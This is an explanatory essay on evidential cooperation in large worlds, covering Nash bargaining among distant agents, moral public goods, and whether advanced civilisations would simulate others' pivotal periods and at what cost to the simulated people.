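He gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets 1 unit of value for each unit that either of them spends on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so x units spent on them in one region are worth √(2x) to him. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each of them spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and everything else on Alice's. Alice then gets 11.3 and Bob 3.85. Both gain because the first few units Alice spends on Bob's goals are worth much more to him than the last few he would have spent on them himself.

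Rescaling anyone's utilities does not change which deal the Nash solution picks. If we multiply Bob's utilities by 100, we multiply every product by 100, so the same deal still has the largest product. The Nash solution also leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a deal. It is compatible with Oesterheld's weighted sum, because any deal in which nobody can gain more without someone else losing maximises some weighted sum of utilities. The cooperators pick the deal first and can then work out the weights.

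The main rival to the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, divides the gains in proportion to the most that each party could have hoped for. Suppose three agents must divide one unit of surplus, and two of them have identical values. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives half to the shared values, as if only one agent held them, while Nash gives them two thirds. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution also rests on more natural principles and is more likely to occur to others. As partial evidence, he mentions Google Scholar searches that found more than ten times as many papers on it, though he grants that Nash's fame may explain this. What human economists write about is also weak evidence of what distant reasoners would find obvious.

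### Whether evidential reasoners could reach the deal

In a Nash equilibrium (which is distinct from the Nash bargaining solution), no agent can do better by changing her own act while everyone else's stays fixed. When values are separable, everyone in such an equilibrium serves their own values, so this concept rules out ECL. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibria, introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which agents may believe that their acts are linked. A pattern of behaviour is a dependency equilibrium if, for each agent, every act she might choose has at least as high an expected value, given that she chooses it, as any alternative has, given that she chooses that instead.

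Treutlein proves that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every type as the Nash equilibrium. The proof constructs beliefs that make following the plan each agent's best option. Each agent thinks that the others will follow the plan if she does, and that they will all serve their own values if she doesn't.

So evidential reasoners could settle on the Nash bargaining solution. But they could equally settle on any other plan that benefits everyone, so the theorem does not help them choose. The theorem also assumes the agents' beliefs, and whether distant agents have any reason to hold those beliefs is the same question about correlation as before. Treutlein adds that an agent cannot fully work out these beliefs before she decides, because the agents she is trying to predict are trying to predict agents like her.

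### No deal, threats and smaller alliances

To calculate how much anyone gains from a deal, we have to assume what would happen without one. Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point. In ordinary bargaining, it is what happens if someone walks away, but in ECL nobody makes or refuses an offer, so it is unclear what the disagreement point is. The natural choice is the Nash equilibrium, where everyone serves their own values.

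Nash proposed that bargainers would start from the threats that most improve their positions. In an example of Treutlein's, Alice and Bob get 3 each if they ignore each other and 4 each if they cooperate. Bob could do something that would lower his own payoff by 1 and Alice's by 6. If the bargaining starts from that threat, the Nash solution gives Bob 4.75 and Alice 2.5, less than the 3 she would get if they ignored each other. This outcome is also a dependency equilibrium, so Treutlein's theorems do not rule out coercion. He thinks threats should matter less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, because nobody in ECL can issue one.

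As an earlier game showed, some cooperators may do better by leaving others out. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each make 3 units for themselves. Alice and Bob can each instead make 2.5 for each of the two of them, or 2 for each of the three. Carol can make at most 0.5 for each of the others. The Nash solution gives Alice and Bob 4.33 each and Carol 5.67, so the person who contributes least gets most. Alice and Bob would get 5 each if they cooperated only with each other.

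Carol can even lose from other people's cooperation. In another example, she benefits by accident from what Alice and Bob do for their own separate goals. Without any deal, Alice and Bob get 5 each and Carol gets 15. A deal between all three could give Alice and Bob 6 each and Carol 17. But Alice and Bob also share a goal, and if they pursue it together, they get 8 each and Carol gets 5. No three-way deal can give Alice and Bob enough to stay in it and also give Carol at least the 15 she would get without a deal.

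Treutlein proves that, when values are separable, there is always some outcome that no group would want to leave, provided that those left out respond by making the best deals they can among themselves, without threats. Such an outcome may still leave someone worse off than if nobody had thought of ECL, as Carol's case shows. People with unusual values have particular reason to worry about this, because a large alliance may gain little from including them.

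### How quickly the gains shrink

In an earlier example with square-root returns, two agents could each gain 41% by dividing their resources evenly between their values. That example gave equal weight to both sets of values. Treutlein examines what happens when each agent thinks that most others share her values.

Suppose there are two types, and every agent gives probability p to another agent's being of the other type. Each has one unit of resources, and investing x in some set of values produces √x. If everyone invests a share s in the other type's values, then an agent expects each of the other agents to produce, by her standards:

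(1 − p) × √(1 − s) + p × √s

The first part comes from agents of her own type and the second from agents of the other type. The total is highest when s = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), where it equals √(p² + (1 − p)²). Without a deal she would expect 1 − p. Because the two types are in symmetric positions, this value of s also gives the Nash solution.

With logarithmic returns, the best share to invest in the other type's values is simply p. The table compares the gains over no trade:

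| Belief p in the other type | Share invested (square root) | Gain (square root) | Gain (logarithmic, 100 units of resources) | Gain (logarithmic, a billion units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The square-root figures match Treutlein's formulas, which he writes in terms of an agent's belief in her own type. He describes the gain as falling roughly quadratically, so halving a small p cuts it to about a quarter. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". When the other type seems rarer, an agent expects fewer partners, and each partner also does less for her under the deal.

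The logarithmic gains fall more slowly, especially when resources are vast. Treutlein connects this with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", a future so rich that reaching a deal matters far more than getting a larger share. The logarithmic percentages depend on the convention that a single unit of resources is worth nothing, so they are less meaningful than the difference in how fast the gains fall.

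Weak correlation between agents with different values reduces the gains in the same way as rarity. Suppose the two types are equally common, but an agent thinks those who share her values are ten times as likely as the other type to make the same decision as her. The other type then has one eleventh of the total weight. With square-root returns, the deal adds only about 0.5% to what her correlated counterparts would have achieved for her values anyway. So ECL could be sound in principle and still give most agents little reason to change what they do, unless some of them have much better opportunities to help others than this symmetrical example allows.

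### What people could do now

Nobody knows all the cooperators' utility functions, and Treutlein presents his model as a theoretical contribution that is not yet ready to apply. Oesterheld still thinks that rough intuitions about fairness could secure many of the benefits, and that some actions make sense even for people who know very little about what distant agents value.

His advice includes giving more weight to widely shared concerns. Justice, welfare and freedom probably matter to many kinds of agents, while loyalty to a particular nation matters to very few. Moving money from local concerns to shared ones should therefore serve the compromise better. But this argument doesn't work for agents who care only about local concerns, since the shift would give them less of what they want.

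Oesterheld also recommends moral pluralism. He is mainly a utilitarian, so he is inclined to judge outcomes by welfare alone. But most cooperators probably care about other things too, so he concludes that ECL gives utilitarians like him a reason to promote a broader mix of values.

Evidential cooperation makes campaigning for one's own values less attractive. Suppose a woman cares more about suffering than most cooperators do, and persuades people to care more about it and less about nature. Her decision is evidence that those who care less about suffering than most are campaigning in the opposite direction elsewhere, so the efforts cancel out. She still has a reason to campaign if her civilisation is far from the average cooperator's view, since everyone could agree to move their own civilisations towards it.

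ECL can give someone a reason to help strangers cooperate with each other. Suppose two groups on Earth are in a prisoner's dilemma. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An outsider who cares about neither group should still act as if she cared about their total payoff if distant cooperators hold both groups' values in equal numbers. That total is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does, so persuading either group to cooperate adds 1 to it, whatever the other group does.

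Oesterheld expects the largest effects to come through artificial intelligence. Programmers could try to give an AI system the compromise utility function directly, but they might get the weights wrong or be mistaken about ECL altogether. He prefers to make sure that advanced AI systems can reason well about decision theory and work out for themselves whether to cooperate. Such a system could correct its designers' mistakes, and could stop compromising if it found that there was nobody to compromise with. Its original values would still affect what the compromise contained. Oesterheld thought in 2017 that this work could be among the most effective options effective altruists had considered. Treutlein cautions that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse.

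### Paying for goods that everyone values

The cooperators described so far help one another by serving values they may not share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines a case where they share some values. A moral public good is something, such as less poverty in distant countries, that many people want for moral reasons. Each person may care too little to pay for it alone, even though all of them would be better off if everyone paid.

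Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", an invented term for something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium. Without cooperation, they all choose simulations. If they all chose consensium instead, there would be a million galaxies of it, which each person would value a thousand times as much as her one galaxy of simulations.

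On Earth, people have an incentive to let others pay for public goods, so governments fund them through taxes. Forethought argues that ECL removes this incentive for agents whose decisions are correlated, because someone who spends her money on herself gets evidence that her counterparts are doing the same. This would apply even to a dictator who controlled all of Earth's resources and had nobody nearby to trade with.

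How much a dollar of consensium brings with it depends on the ratio of correlated agents who value consensium to those who share the spender's private goals. Forethought suggests that this ratio could exceed 10³⁰ if agents with quite different private goals reason alike. But its authors disagree with each other about how closely private goals and ways of reasoning are related, and so about the size of the ratio.

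A proper calculation would also weight each agent by how strongly she is correlated with the spender. Suppose the spender has a correlation of 50 points with agents who share her private goals and 0.01 points with everyone else. Each agent who shares her private goals then counts as much as 5,000 who don't. If she values her private goals a thousand times as much as consensium, consensium is the better choice only if the others outnumber those who share her private goals by more than about five million to one. That may well be true in a large world, because private goals can be extremely specific. For example, if she cares only about her own consumption, nobody else shares her private goal.

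This makes moral public goods a more promising use of ECL than exchanges of favours between agents with unrelated goals. A cooperator can promote something she already values and understands, and when her near-copies do the same, they produce more of it. She still needs some idea of which of her values are widely shared.

Whether ECL would lead people to spend more on consensium depends largely on how their preferences work. Forethought's example assumes that a person's thousandth galaxy of simulations is worth as much to her as the first. People today act more as if they set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes, and they rarely give a larger share when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they had thought. If they treated consensium the same way, ECL would not lead them to spend more on it.

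Cooperators might also agree on the wrong goods. For example, Forethought mentions that many people might be willing to jointly fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Cooperators also wouldn't necessarily choose the goods with the broadest appeal. A nationalist who values his country's benefit a hundred times as much as consensium would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people on Earth, because the smaller group would produce ten times as much value by his standards.

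## Why cooperators might simulate the pivotal periods of others

To strike deals like these, cooperators need a rough idea of what the others value and how common each set of values is. People today can only make educated guesses. A civilisation that controlled many galaxies could do more, and Richard Ngo has suggested that it might simulate how other civilisations develop. The reasoning goes like this:

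1. A cooperator can do more for distant values if she knows more about them.
2. Every civilisation that lasts goes through a pivotal period, which settles its values and who holds power.
3. Theory alone cannot predict how these periods end.
4. Simulating many of them would show how often they end in each way.
5. For a rich enough civilisation, this knowledge is worth more than the simulations cost.

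The simulations would provide a sample of how civilisations develop, but would not show what any particular distant civilisation is like, because no signal from it ever arrives. The simulator picks starting conditions that probably occur in many places, such as a certain kind of planet and species, lets the history run and records the result. With 10,000 independent histories, she could estimate the share of civilisations that end up with some set of values to within about one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, however many civilisations the world contains.

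Running more histories would not help the simulator if she picked the wrong starting conditions. Suppose someone released gas from a bottle an hour ago and it has since filled the room. It is easy to write down an arrangement of the molecules that looks plausible now, but hardly any of these arrangements would lead back to the bottle if time ran backwards. Similarly, a simulated history can look realistic even though the laws of physics would almost never produce it. The simulator can reduce this risk by starting from early, simple conditions and running forwards, but then she has much more history to compute.

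The pivotal period is the natural part to study because earlier periods leave the outcome open and later ones add little once values have stopped changing. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Ngo mentions an extreme case from discussions of AI risk, in which the values that decide the future emerge from the training of a single AI system and are then copied everywhere the civilisation can reach. A simulator who watched that project would learn what billions of galaxies will be used for. But if values keep drifting for millions of years, or distant colonies develop different values, she would learn much less from the pivotal period and would have to follow a far larger civilisation for far longer.

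### What cooperators could learn more cheaply

Oesterheld considered ways to learn distant values without simulations. One is to study the people on Earth who are most likely to reason superrationally. He cites surveys of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the newer decision theory developed. About ten times as many of its members would take one box in Newcomb's problem as would take both, and the members are mostly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But the first people to adopt an idea are rarely typical of those who adopt it later. In 1970, using a computer took technical skills that few people had, so a survey of computer users then would have given a poor picture of computer users today.

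People's views about distant societies may be a better guide, since cooperators would act on each other's wishes about distant places. Oesterheld describes a 2013 study in which Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana or success against climate change. People's support for the change depended mainly on whether they thought it would make future people more caring and moral, and less on how they thought it would affect crime, poverty or economic development. If other species are similar, cooperators could do a lot for each other by making their own societies kinder. Oesterheld treats the finding only as an illustration, because psychology studies often fail to replicate and this one was not about aliens.

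Oesterheld's other method is to study the processes that produce values. On the usual scientific picture, almost all civilisations consist of evolved beings or their descendants, so one can ask whether biological or cultural evolution would tend to produce a given human value elsewhere. He is reasonably confident that many aliens care about satisfying the preferences of others who can return favours, but he warns against inventing stories that make human customs seem universal. He also notes that civilisations that destroy themselves or never leave their planets should get less weight, and that the AI systems a species builds may not share its values.

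Others have looked for similar shortcuts. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) draws on astrobiology and on research into how environments shape thinking. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggests that simple facts about a civilisation's past might help predict the values of the AI it builds. These include whether the AI came from a process like evolution or from something like a copied brain, and how much time passed between some earlier milestone and the AI's creation. He offers these as possible predictors and has no evidence about which would work.

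Oesterheld thinks that fully understanding these processes would in principle be enough to map the values of distant civilisations, but that in practice their results are probably very hard to predict. This supports the premise that theory alone is not enough, at least for anyone reasoning at a human level, though a civilisation able to simulate whole planets would also be much better at theory.

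The methods that use few resources are also best at finding values that many civilisations share, which are the values that matter for moral public goods. A cooperator who wants to fund something that nearly everyone cares about does not need to know whether 12% or 15% of civilisations also value solitude. Simulations would be most useful for exchanges between agents with unrelated goals, where the terms depend on how many agents hold each set of values.

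### Testing a science of civilisations

Ngo imagines that an advanced civilisation would create a science of how civilisations develop, and use it to predict what values and forms of government others end up with. He calls this science "psychohistory", after the fictional one in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. A civilisation that spans galaxies would be extraordinarily complicated, but Ngo argues that a few principles explain a great deal in many fields where huge numbers of individuals interact, including evolution and economics. He also expects large civilisations to consist of fairly independent parts, so a researcher could learn a lot by studying one part at a time.

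The main obstacle is a lack of data, because the researchers would begin with only their own history. They could test their theories by running simulations and, if they ever met aliens, by studying the aliens' history. Ngo expects the theories to widen in stages. The earliest might cover only species much like humans. Later ones could cover other species on Earth-like planets, then life on very different planets, and eventually civilisations under other laws of physics.

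In this proposal, simulations are experiments for testing theories, so a civilisation might need relatively few of them. Suppose one theory predicts that 20% of human-like species end up under a single ruler and another predicts 60%. A few dozen simulated histories would usually show which is closer to the truth. Once the researchers trusted a theory, they could calculate its predictions for cases they had never simulated. If no theory worked, they would need new simulations for every kind of species and planet.

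Ngo thinks cooperation would work best if a few principles lead civilisations towards a small number of outcomes. In his example, some civilisations prize happiness above all and keep many of their people in pleasant illusions, while the rest prize truth and live unhappily in pursuit of it. Each kind could give the other much of what it wants while giving up little itself. If the underlying principles are simple, both kinds are likely to discover them and reach similar conclusions about which other civilisations exist, so they would probably realise that they could help each other. Ngo adds that many civilisations would try to make themselves easy to predict, to attract more help.

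Cooperation works best when principles are simple and outcomes are few, but a modest number of simulations would then be enough, which is a problem for the argument that cooperators would simulate on a vast scale. If outcomes are so varied that only an enormous sample could show their range, different civilisations will probably reach different conclusions about them, and the gains from cooperating will be smaller. A large simulation programme makes most sense between these extremes, where history is too irregular to predict from theory but regular enough for distant researchers to reach similar conclusions.

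### Biology or history

Another argument against the need to simulate pivotal periods is that a cooperator could learn most of what it needs to know about a species from its biology. Human cultures and technologies have changed many times, but humans have stayed much the same animals, attached to family, status, comfort and play. If the human values that last are just these desires worked out more fully, a simulator would do better to study the evolution of many species and skip their later history.

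Later history may matter as well. People in a technological society try to predict one another and change their behaviour in response. A government that foresees a coup prevents it, and a company that sees how its rival is winning copies the method. Such patterns disappear once people notice them, so a simulator might have to run the whole history to find out who wins. The winner could matter a lot, since a dictator and a parliament of the same species might use a galaxy in very different ways.

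Oesterheld also thinks that human values fall into the groups they do partly by accident. Many people hold most of the moral views in the Bible and many hold most of those in the Quran, but few hold an even mixture. If events had gone slightly differently, the Bible might have included an instruction to fast during Ramadan. He expects such variations to exist somewhere in a large enough world, and to be about as common as the religions we know.

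Accidents of this sort make a single civilisation hard to predict, but they may matter little to a cooperator trying to benefit a whole population. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die this year without knowing which ones. Similarly, if a thousand small accidents shape each civilisation's values, their effects may largely cancel out across the population, and the cooperator could predict the average from theory. Simulations would be more useful if the outcome usually depends on one or two decisive events, such as who first controls a powerful technology, and theory gives no good estimate of how often each side wins.

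Even that may not matter if civilisations converge later. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that societies with AI advisers and reliable ways of redesigning themselves might come to hold the same values. He does not think continuing human disagreement is strong evidence against this, because material and technological conditions will change so much. He also suggests that AI systems that fail to share their makers' values might nearly all go wrong in the same direction. If either is true, the outcome of a pivotal period would depend much less on who won it, and cooperators would need to simulate fewer of them. Nobody yet understands these processes well enough to say how likely either is.

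### Reusing a shared past

A simulator does not have to start every history from the beginning. In his talk *Why Now?*, Jaan Tallinn (2012), an entrepreneur who launched Skype, describes how it could save effort by concentrating its computing on the final part of each history. He was not talking about ECL. In his scenario, superintelligences want to find each other and communicate, but light is too slow and never reaches the most distant parts of the universe. They therefore simulate many possible superintelligences and talk to the most interesting ones.

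Many of these possible minds share most of their past, so it would be wasteful to compute that past more than once. Tallinn compares the method to rendering a film, then erasing the last frame and rendering it slightly differently, then erasing the last two frames, and so on. A simulator of human history could compute everything up to 1914 once, save the result and restart from there with small changes to see how else the twentieth century could have gone. Each new history would have its own branching points, so the number of simulated moments would rise exponentially towards the end.

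If the number of branches doubles every decade, the last decade of a long simulation takes about half of the total computing. The decade before it takes about a quarter and the one before that about an eighth, so the last three decades together take about 7/8.

This works only if the branching goes on long enough to outweigh the single shared past. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, or 30,000 decades. The table shows how the computation divides between the past and the branches if a simulator computes that past once, the number of branches then doubles every decade, and each simulated decade takes the same amount of computation.

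| Decades of doubling | Histories at the end | Decades simulated after branching starts | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 | 6% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 65,534 | 69% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 2.1 million | 99% |

Recent decades would take more computation than earlier ones, because they contain far more people and a simulator could compute the Stone Age in less detail. More of the computation would therefore fall near the end of the simulated history. If she also had to simulate billions of years of evolution, a larger share would fall in earlier periods.

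Branches that share a past are also a poor substitute for separate histories. Suppose that half the variation in what civilisations value comes from their biology and early history, and half from what happens after the branching point. A simulator who runs a thousand branches from one past learns a lot about the later half but has only one example of the earlier half. If she runs a hundred branches from each of ten pasts, she still has a thousand endings, but the expected squared error of her estimate of what civilisations value is about a tenth as large.

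Statisticians face the same choice when they decide whether to interview more people in one village or travel to another. With one branching point, their rule for the best number of branches from each past is:

branches = √(R × V)

Here R is the computing needed to simulate a new past divided by the computing needed to simulate a new branch, and V is the variation that arises after the branching point divided by the variation that arises before it. If R is 10,000 and V is 1, she should run 100 branches from each past, and those branches would use only about 1% of her computing. They would use more than half only if V were greater than R, so in this example more than 10,000 times as much variation would have to arise after the branching point as before it.

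The simulator would concentrate her computing in the pivotal period if she could produce earlier history with little computation, or if she only wanted to know about civilisations with nearly the same past as her own. But civilisations that similar to hers are not very useful partners. Ngo imagines a world in which the Industrial Revolution happened in China. We could probably work out a lot about what its people would want, such as respect for Confucian teachings, but Chinese traditions already have considerable influence in our world, so their supporters have probably secured the easiest gains.

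### How detailed the simulations must be

The computing power needed to simulate each history depends on how closely the simulation has to follow the people in it. *Building an Ancestor Simulation* describes a small program that models an ancient society as groups of 7 to 15 people and leaves out their individual minds. This was partly because computer memory was limited, but the post also argues that studying groups is a good way to learn about past societies.

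For most of history, a coarse model may be enough for a simulator who wants to know how common various outcomes are. It might reproduce the frequency of famines, migrations and revolutions quite well without getting every event right, just as a climate model can be useful without predicting the weather on a particular day in 2080.

Pivotal periods are harder to simplify, because the outcome could depend on a handful of people. If one person ends up controlling a civilisation's most powerful technology, cooperators could not learn what that person wants from a model of average group behaviour. They may also need to know what people would value after long reflection, which could require a detailed model of how those people think. A simulator could trust a coarse model only after checking it against more detailed ones, so she would still have to simulate some histories in detail. A sensible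 approach would be to model a few important people closely and everyone else roughly. This would require less computation and might reduce the number of simulated people who are conscious.

Very detailed knowledge would be more valuable if some partners had vastly more computing power. Ngo reports Carl Shulman's remark that civilisations in universes with huge or infinite amounts of computation might offer a great deal to civilisations with less, in return for having their more peculiar preferences satisfied. A civilisation with less computing power would then have good reason to find out exactly what those preferences were, although it could hardly reproduce such a partner in a simulation.

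### How much a civilisation would spend

A simple formula illustrates the trade-off between learning about distant values and serving them. Suppose a civilisation has a fixed budget for ECL and spends a share s of it on simulations. Let its help then be s/(s + c) times as effective as it would be with perfect knowledge, where c is the share at which help becomes half as effective as it could be. The civilisation has 1 − s left to spend on helping, so the good it does is:

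(1 − s) × s/(s + c)

This is highest when s = √(c² + c) − c. The best share is about 0.1% if c is one in a million, 9% if c is 1%, and 23% if c is 10%. When c is 1%, the civilisation achieves about 82% of what it could if it had perfect knowledge without spending resources to get it.

The formula overstates the case for simulating because it assumes that help is worthless without simulations. Even without them, a cooperator would have some idea of what others want from evolutionary theory and common sense. If that knowledge made her help half as effective as perfect knowledge would, the best share at c = 1% would fall from 9% to 6%. If it made her help 90% as effective, the best share would be about 2%, and at just over 99% it would be zero.

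These figures are also shares of the budget for ECL, which may itself be small. In the earlier example with square-root returns, an agent who thought the other type was rare invested only 1.2% of her resources in its values. Nine per cent of that is about 0.1% of her total resources.

Richer civilisations would devote a smaller share of their energy to simulations, but a larger total amount. Suppose c is 1% for a civilisation with the energy of one star. For a civilisation with 100 billion stars, the same simulations would take a share 100 billion times smaller, and the best share to devote would be about 0.00003%. That is the energy of about 30,000 stars, compared with less than a tenth of one star for the poorer civilisation. The total grows because, under this formula, more simulations always improve the help a little. If knowledge stopped being useful after the first million histories,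 even the richest civilisation would have no reason to run more, and the energy it used would level off.

Rich cooperators could therefore run an enormous number of simulations using only a tiny fraction of their resources. But we can't conclude from the formula that they would, because nobody knows the value of c or how quickly further knowledge stops being useful.

### The harm of recreating history

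Harm to the simulated people may be a bigger drawback than energy use. A simulation detailed enough to show how people settle their values might contain conscious people, and a faithful one would repeat the original period's wars, diseases and bereavements. Ten thousand simulated periods with eight billion people in each would contain 80 trillion people. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) argues that delaying work on preventing catastrophes connected with simulations would be harmful.

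Even cooperators who are indifferent to suffering have reason to care whether their simulations are painful. Many of the agents they hope to help probably mind suffering, so the compromise utility function would count it as a loss. A decision to run painful simulations would also be evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere were running them. Oesterheld therefore advises against creating simulations if being in one is bad.

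The spending formula can include this harm. Suppose each unit spent on simulations does h times as much harm as a unit of perfectly informed help does good. The best share becomes:

s = √((c² + c)/(1 + h)) − c

With c at 1%, the share falls from 9% to 6% when h is 1, to 2% when h is 10, and to zero when h is 100. Cooperators would therefore run fewer simulations if the harm were moderate, but they would still run some, because they would learn so much from the first few histories. They would run none only if the harm were very large compared with the good that informed help could do, or if they had already learned most of what they needed from research that used fewer resources.

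One reply to the whole argument is that efficient traders would simulate very few such histories. Pivotal periods are often miserable to live through, and agents who are good at finding mutually beneficial deals should be able to find one that does not require recreating billions of unhappy lives. They could reason about which values and norms almost any civilisation would accept, which takes far less computation than simulating whole histories and hurts nobody. They could also use coarse models without conscious inhabitants, or stop a simulation as soon as its outcome was clear.

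The reply is a convincing argument that cooperators who count suffering against a simulation would not keep running histories that taught them almost nothing. It is a weaker reason to expect no simulations at all, because some facts about pivotal periods may be available only from detailed runs. Leaving out the suffering could also make the results unreliable, since wars and losses help shape what people value. Simulators could compensate the inhabitants with good lives afterwards, but this would take more resources and would not undo what had happened to them.

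### Simulations run for other reasons

Cooperators might not have to run all of the simulations themselves. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Davidson points out that people might simulate a period like ours for entertainment, or as social science, to explore how history could have gone. These simulations would also contain information about who gains power after AGI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade acausally. Davidson expects the simulations' owners to sell this information to anyone interested in acausal trade, who would then run fewer simulations of their own. The buyers and sellers would be in the same universe, since nobody can buy anything from a universe they cannot contact.

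Commenters on the post raised several difficulties, including that people often produce useful information without selling it. For instance, a shop's security camera records how pedestrians move around a street, but town planners rarely buy the footage. A sale requires the owner to know a buyer exists, and the price has to cover the trouble of extracting the information. Davidson's claim is more plausible if simulations are expensive and the buyers are rich and well known.

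Simulations made for entertainment could also give a misleading sample. One commenter imagined a producer who runs an event ten times and continues with the most exciting result. If a dramatic war breaks out in 10% of runs and the producer always picks a run with the war when there is one, 65% of the published histories will include the war. A buyer could correct for this if she knew the producer's method, and would not need to if she had all ten runs. Otherwise, she cannot tell how common the war really is, so the information is worth less to her.

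Some simulations might also produce results too late to change much, either because they take place late in the universe's history, when few resources remain to trade with, or because the civilisation has already committed to its acausal deals. Another commenter thought neighbours might instead use the information in ordinary bargaining, for example to work out how much each had contributed to a joint project.

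A more general objection in the same discussion is that civilisations could free-ride. No civilisation can simulate all the others, so each can only study a sample and base its trades on the statistics. A civilisation could then save the resources that simulating takes and still benefit from what others do for civilisations like it. If enough of them did this, the trade might collapse. Bostrom describes a similar problem with AI systems that each want others to build some object. If the others will build it anyway, an AI gains by not doing its share. He notes that not every AI can do this, because there would then be nothing left to exploit, but he thinks very little trade might survive.

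Davidson answers that the number of simulators grows with the number of civilisations, so if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated a million times on average. Civilisations could then engage in simulation-based trade by rewarding only those they see treating others well. Evidential cooperators have a different reason not to cut back on research, which is also their reason for funding moral public goods, but it is only as strong as the correlation between them.

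If Davidson is right, existing simulations would reduce the number that cooperators had to run and the suffering they would be responsible for. But buying information from them would make running simulations more profitable, so cooperators might end up paying for more simulated history than they would have created themselves.

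## Whether learning about others undermines cooperation with them

ECL works because a cooperator does not know what the others have chosen, so her own choice is evidence about theirs. She might simulate a civilisation's whole history to learn how to help more effectively, but the simulation might also reveal exactly what that civilisation chose. Her choice would then no longer be evidence about its choice, and she could lose her reason to help.

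### The postal worker

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with a version of the donation game in which the players reply by postcard. You write C, for "cooperate", on yours and take it to the post office. The staff there have handled these replies for years and can predict them almost perfectly. They now tell every player what they expect the others to do and let her change her answer, and their predictions are still nearly always right. The clerk reads your card and tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect and one will cooperate.

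Whatever you write, you can now expect $2 from the lone cooperator. You end up with $2 if you cooperate and $7 if you defect, so even an evidential reasoner defects. She would also defect if the clerk had said that all nineteen would cooperate, because she would then expect $38 from cooperating and $43 from defecting. Nearly all the players defect because each hears a prediction like this. Each does better by using the information once she has it, but they would all have earned more if the clerk had told them nothing. Oesterheld adapts a remark by Paul Almond to conclude that "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

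A report does not have to be perfect to do this. Suppose a woman thinks another agent is 60% likely to cooperate if she does and 40% likely if she doesn't. Then she hears that the agent defects, from a source that is right 99% of the time. The chance that the agent will cooperate after all is now:

- if she cooperates: (0.6 × 0.01) ÷ (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 0.015
- if she defects: (0.4 × 0.01) ÷ (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 0.007

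Her choice used to change the other agent's chance of cooperating by 20 percentage points, and now it changes it by less than one. The effect shrinks by the same amount if the source says that the agent cooperates, since the two figures are then about 0.993 and 0.985. When only two agents are involved, the benefit of helping must exceed the cost divided by this effect, so the necessary ratio of benefit to cost climbs steeply as the source becomes more reliable:

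| How often the source is right | Effect of her choice | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 20 points | 5 |
| 70% | 17 points | 6 |
| 90% | 7 points | 14 |
| 99% | 0.8 points | 121 |
| 99.9% | 0.08 points | 1,201 |

### Whose choices she learns

In the postal worker's game, the people you can help are also the people who can help you, but in a large world they may be different people. Finnveden describes three people in a ring, each of whom can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on her right. Before deciding, each learns whether the person on her right has paid, except that one of them receives a random answer so that the process can start. After Alice, one of the three, learns this, her choice is poor evidence about the person on her right, but that person could never have sent her money. Only the person on her left can do that, and Alice has learned nothing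 about what that person will do. If Alice's paying makes it 20 percentage points more likely that the person on her left will pay, she expects to gain 0.2 × $10 − $1 = $1.

Finnveden thinks a person should probably pay whether or not her neighbour did, because the argument for paying is the same in both cases. Someone who simulates other civilisations is in a similar position. The civilisations she studies to help them are unlikely to be the ones that help her, so losing her correlation with them matters little.

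However, a sample of choices is also evidence about civilisations outside the sample. Suppose she starts out as unsure about the overall rate of cooperation as if she had seen two civilisations cooperate and two defect, and she treats her own decision as one more case. She then estimates the rate at three in five (60%) if she cooperates and two in five (40%) if she defects, the same as before. Once she has watched n other civilisations decide, the two estimates differ by only 1/(n + 5), which is 1 percentage point after 95 civilisations and about 0.01 points after 10,000. This also holds for her estimates about civilisations she never simulates.

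This calculation treats her as a random member of the population. If some civilisations reason much as she does, her decision is better evidence of what they do than the overall rate is. It stops being evidence about them only if she can identify them in the sample and see what they did.

Even a general fall in correlation would not necessarily end cooperation. In a large world, whether she should help depends on the ratio of her correlation with agents who have other values to her correlation with agents who share hers. In the two-group example, this ratio had to be more than a third. Suppose the two correlations start at 20 and 50 points, a ratio of 0.4. If learning about others' choices cuts both to a tenth of their size, the ratio stays the same and she should still help. But if it cuts only the first, to 2 points, the ratio falls to 0.04 and she should stop.

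The second outcome is a danger for a simulator, because she has most to learn from civilisations whose values differ from her own. If she watches thousands of these civilisations make decisions, but only a few that share her values, she will weaken the correlation that favours helping and leave intact the correlation that counts against it.

### What she can learn without learning the choice

A simulated history could show what a civilisation values, how common that kind of civilisation is, and whether it cooperates. Cooperators need a rough idea of the first two to make deals. A simulator could learn what a civilisation values by running its history until its values have settled, and stop before it decides whether to cooperate. She could also estimate how common each set of values is by repeating this many times and counting the outcomes. The simulations that Davidson describes in *If we're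 in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* would also show whether the people in power want to trade acausally. A cautious evidential cooperator might prefer not to learn this.

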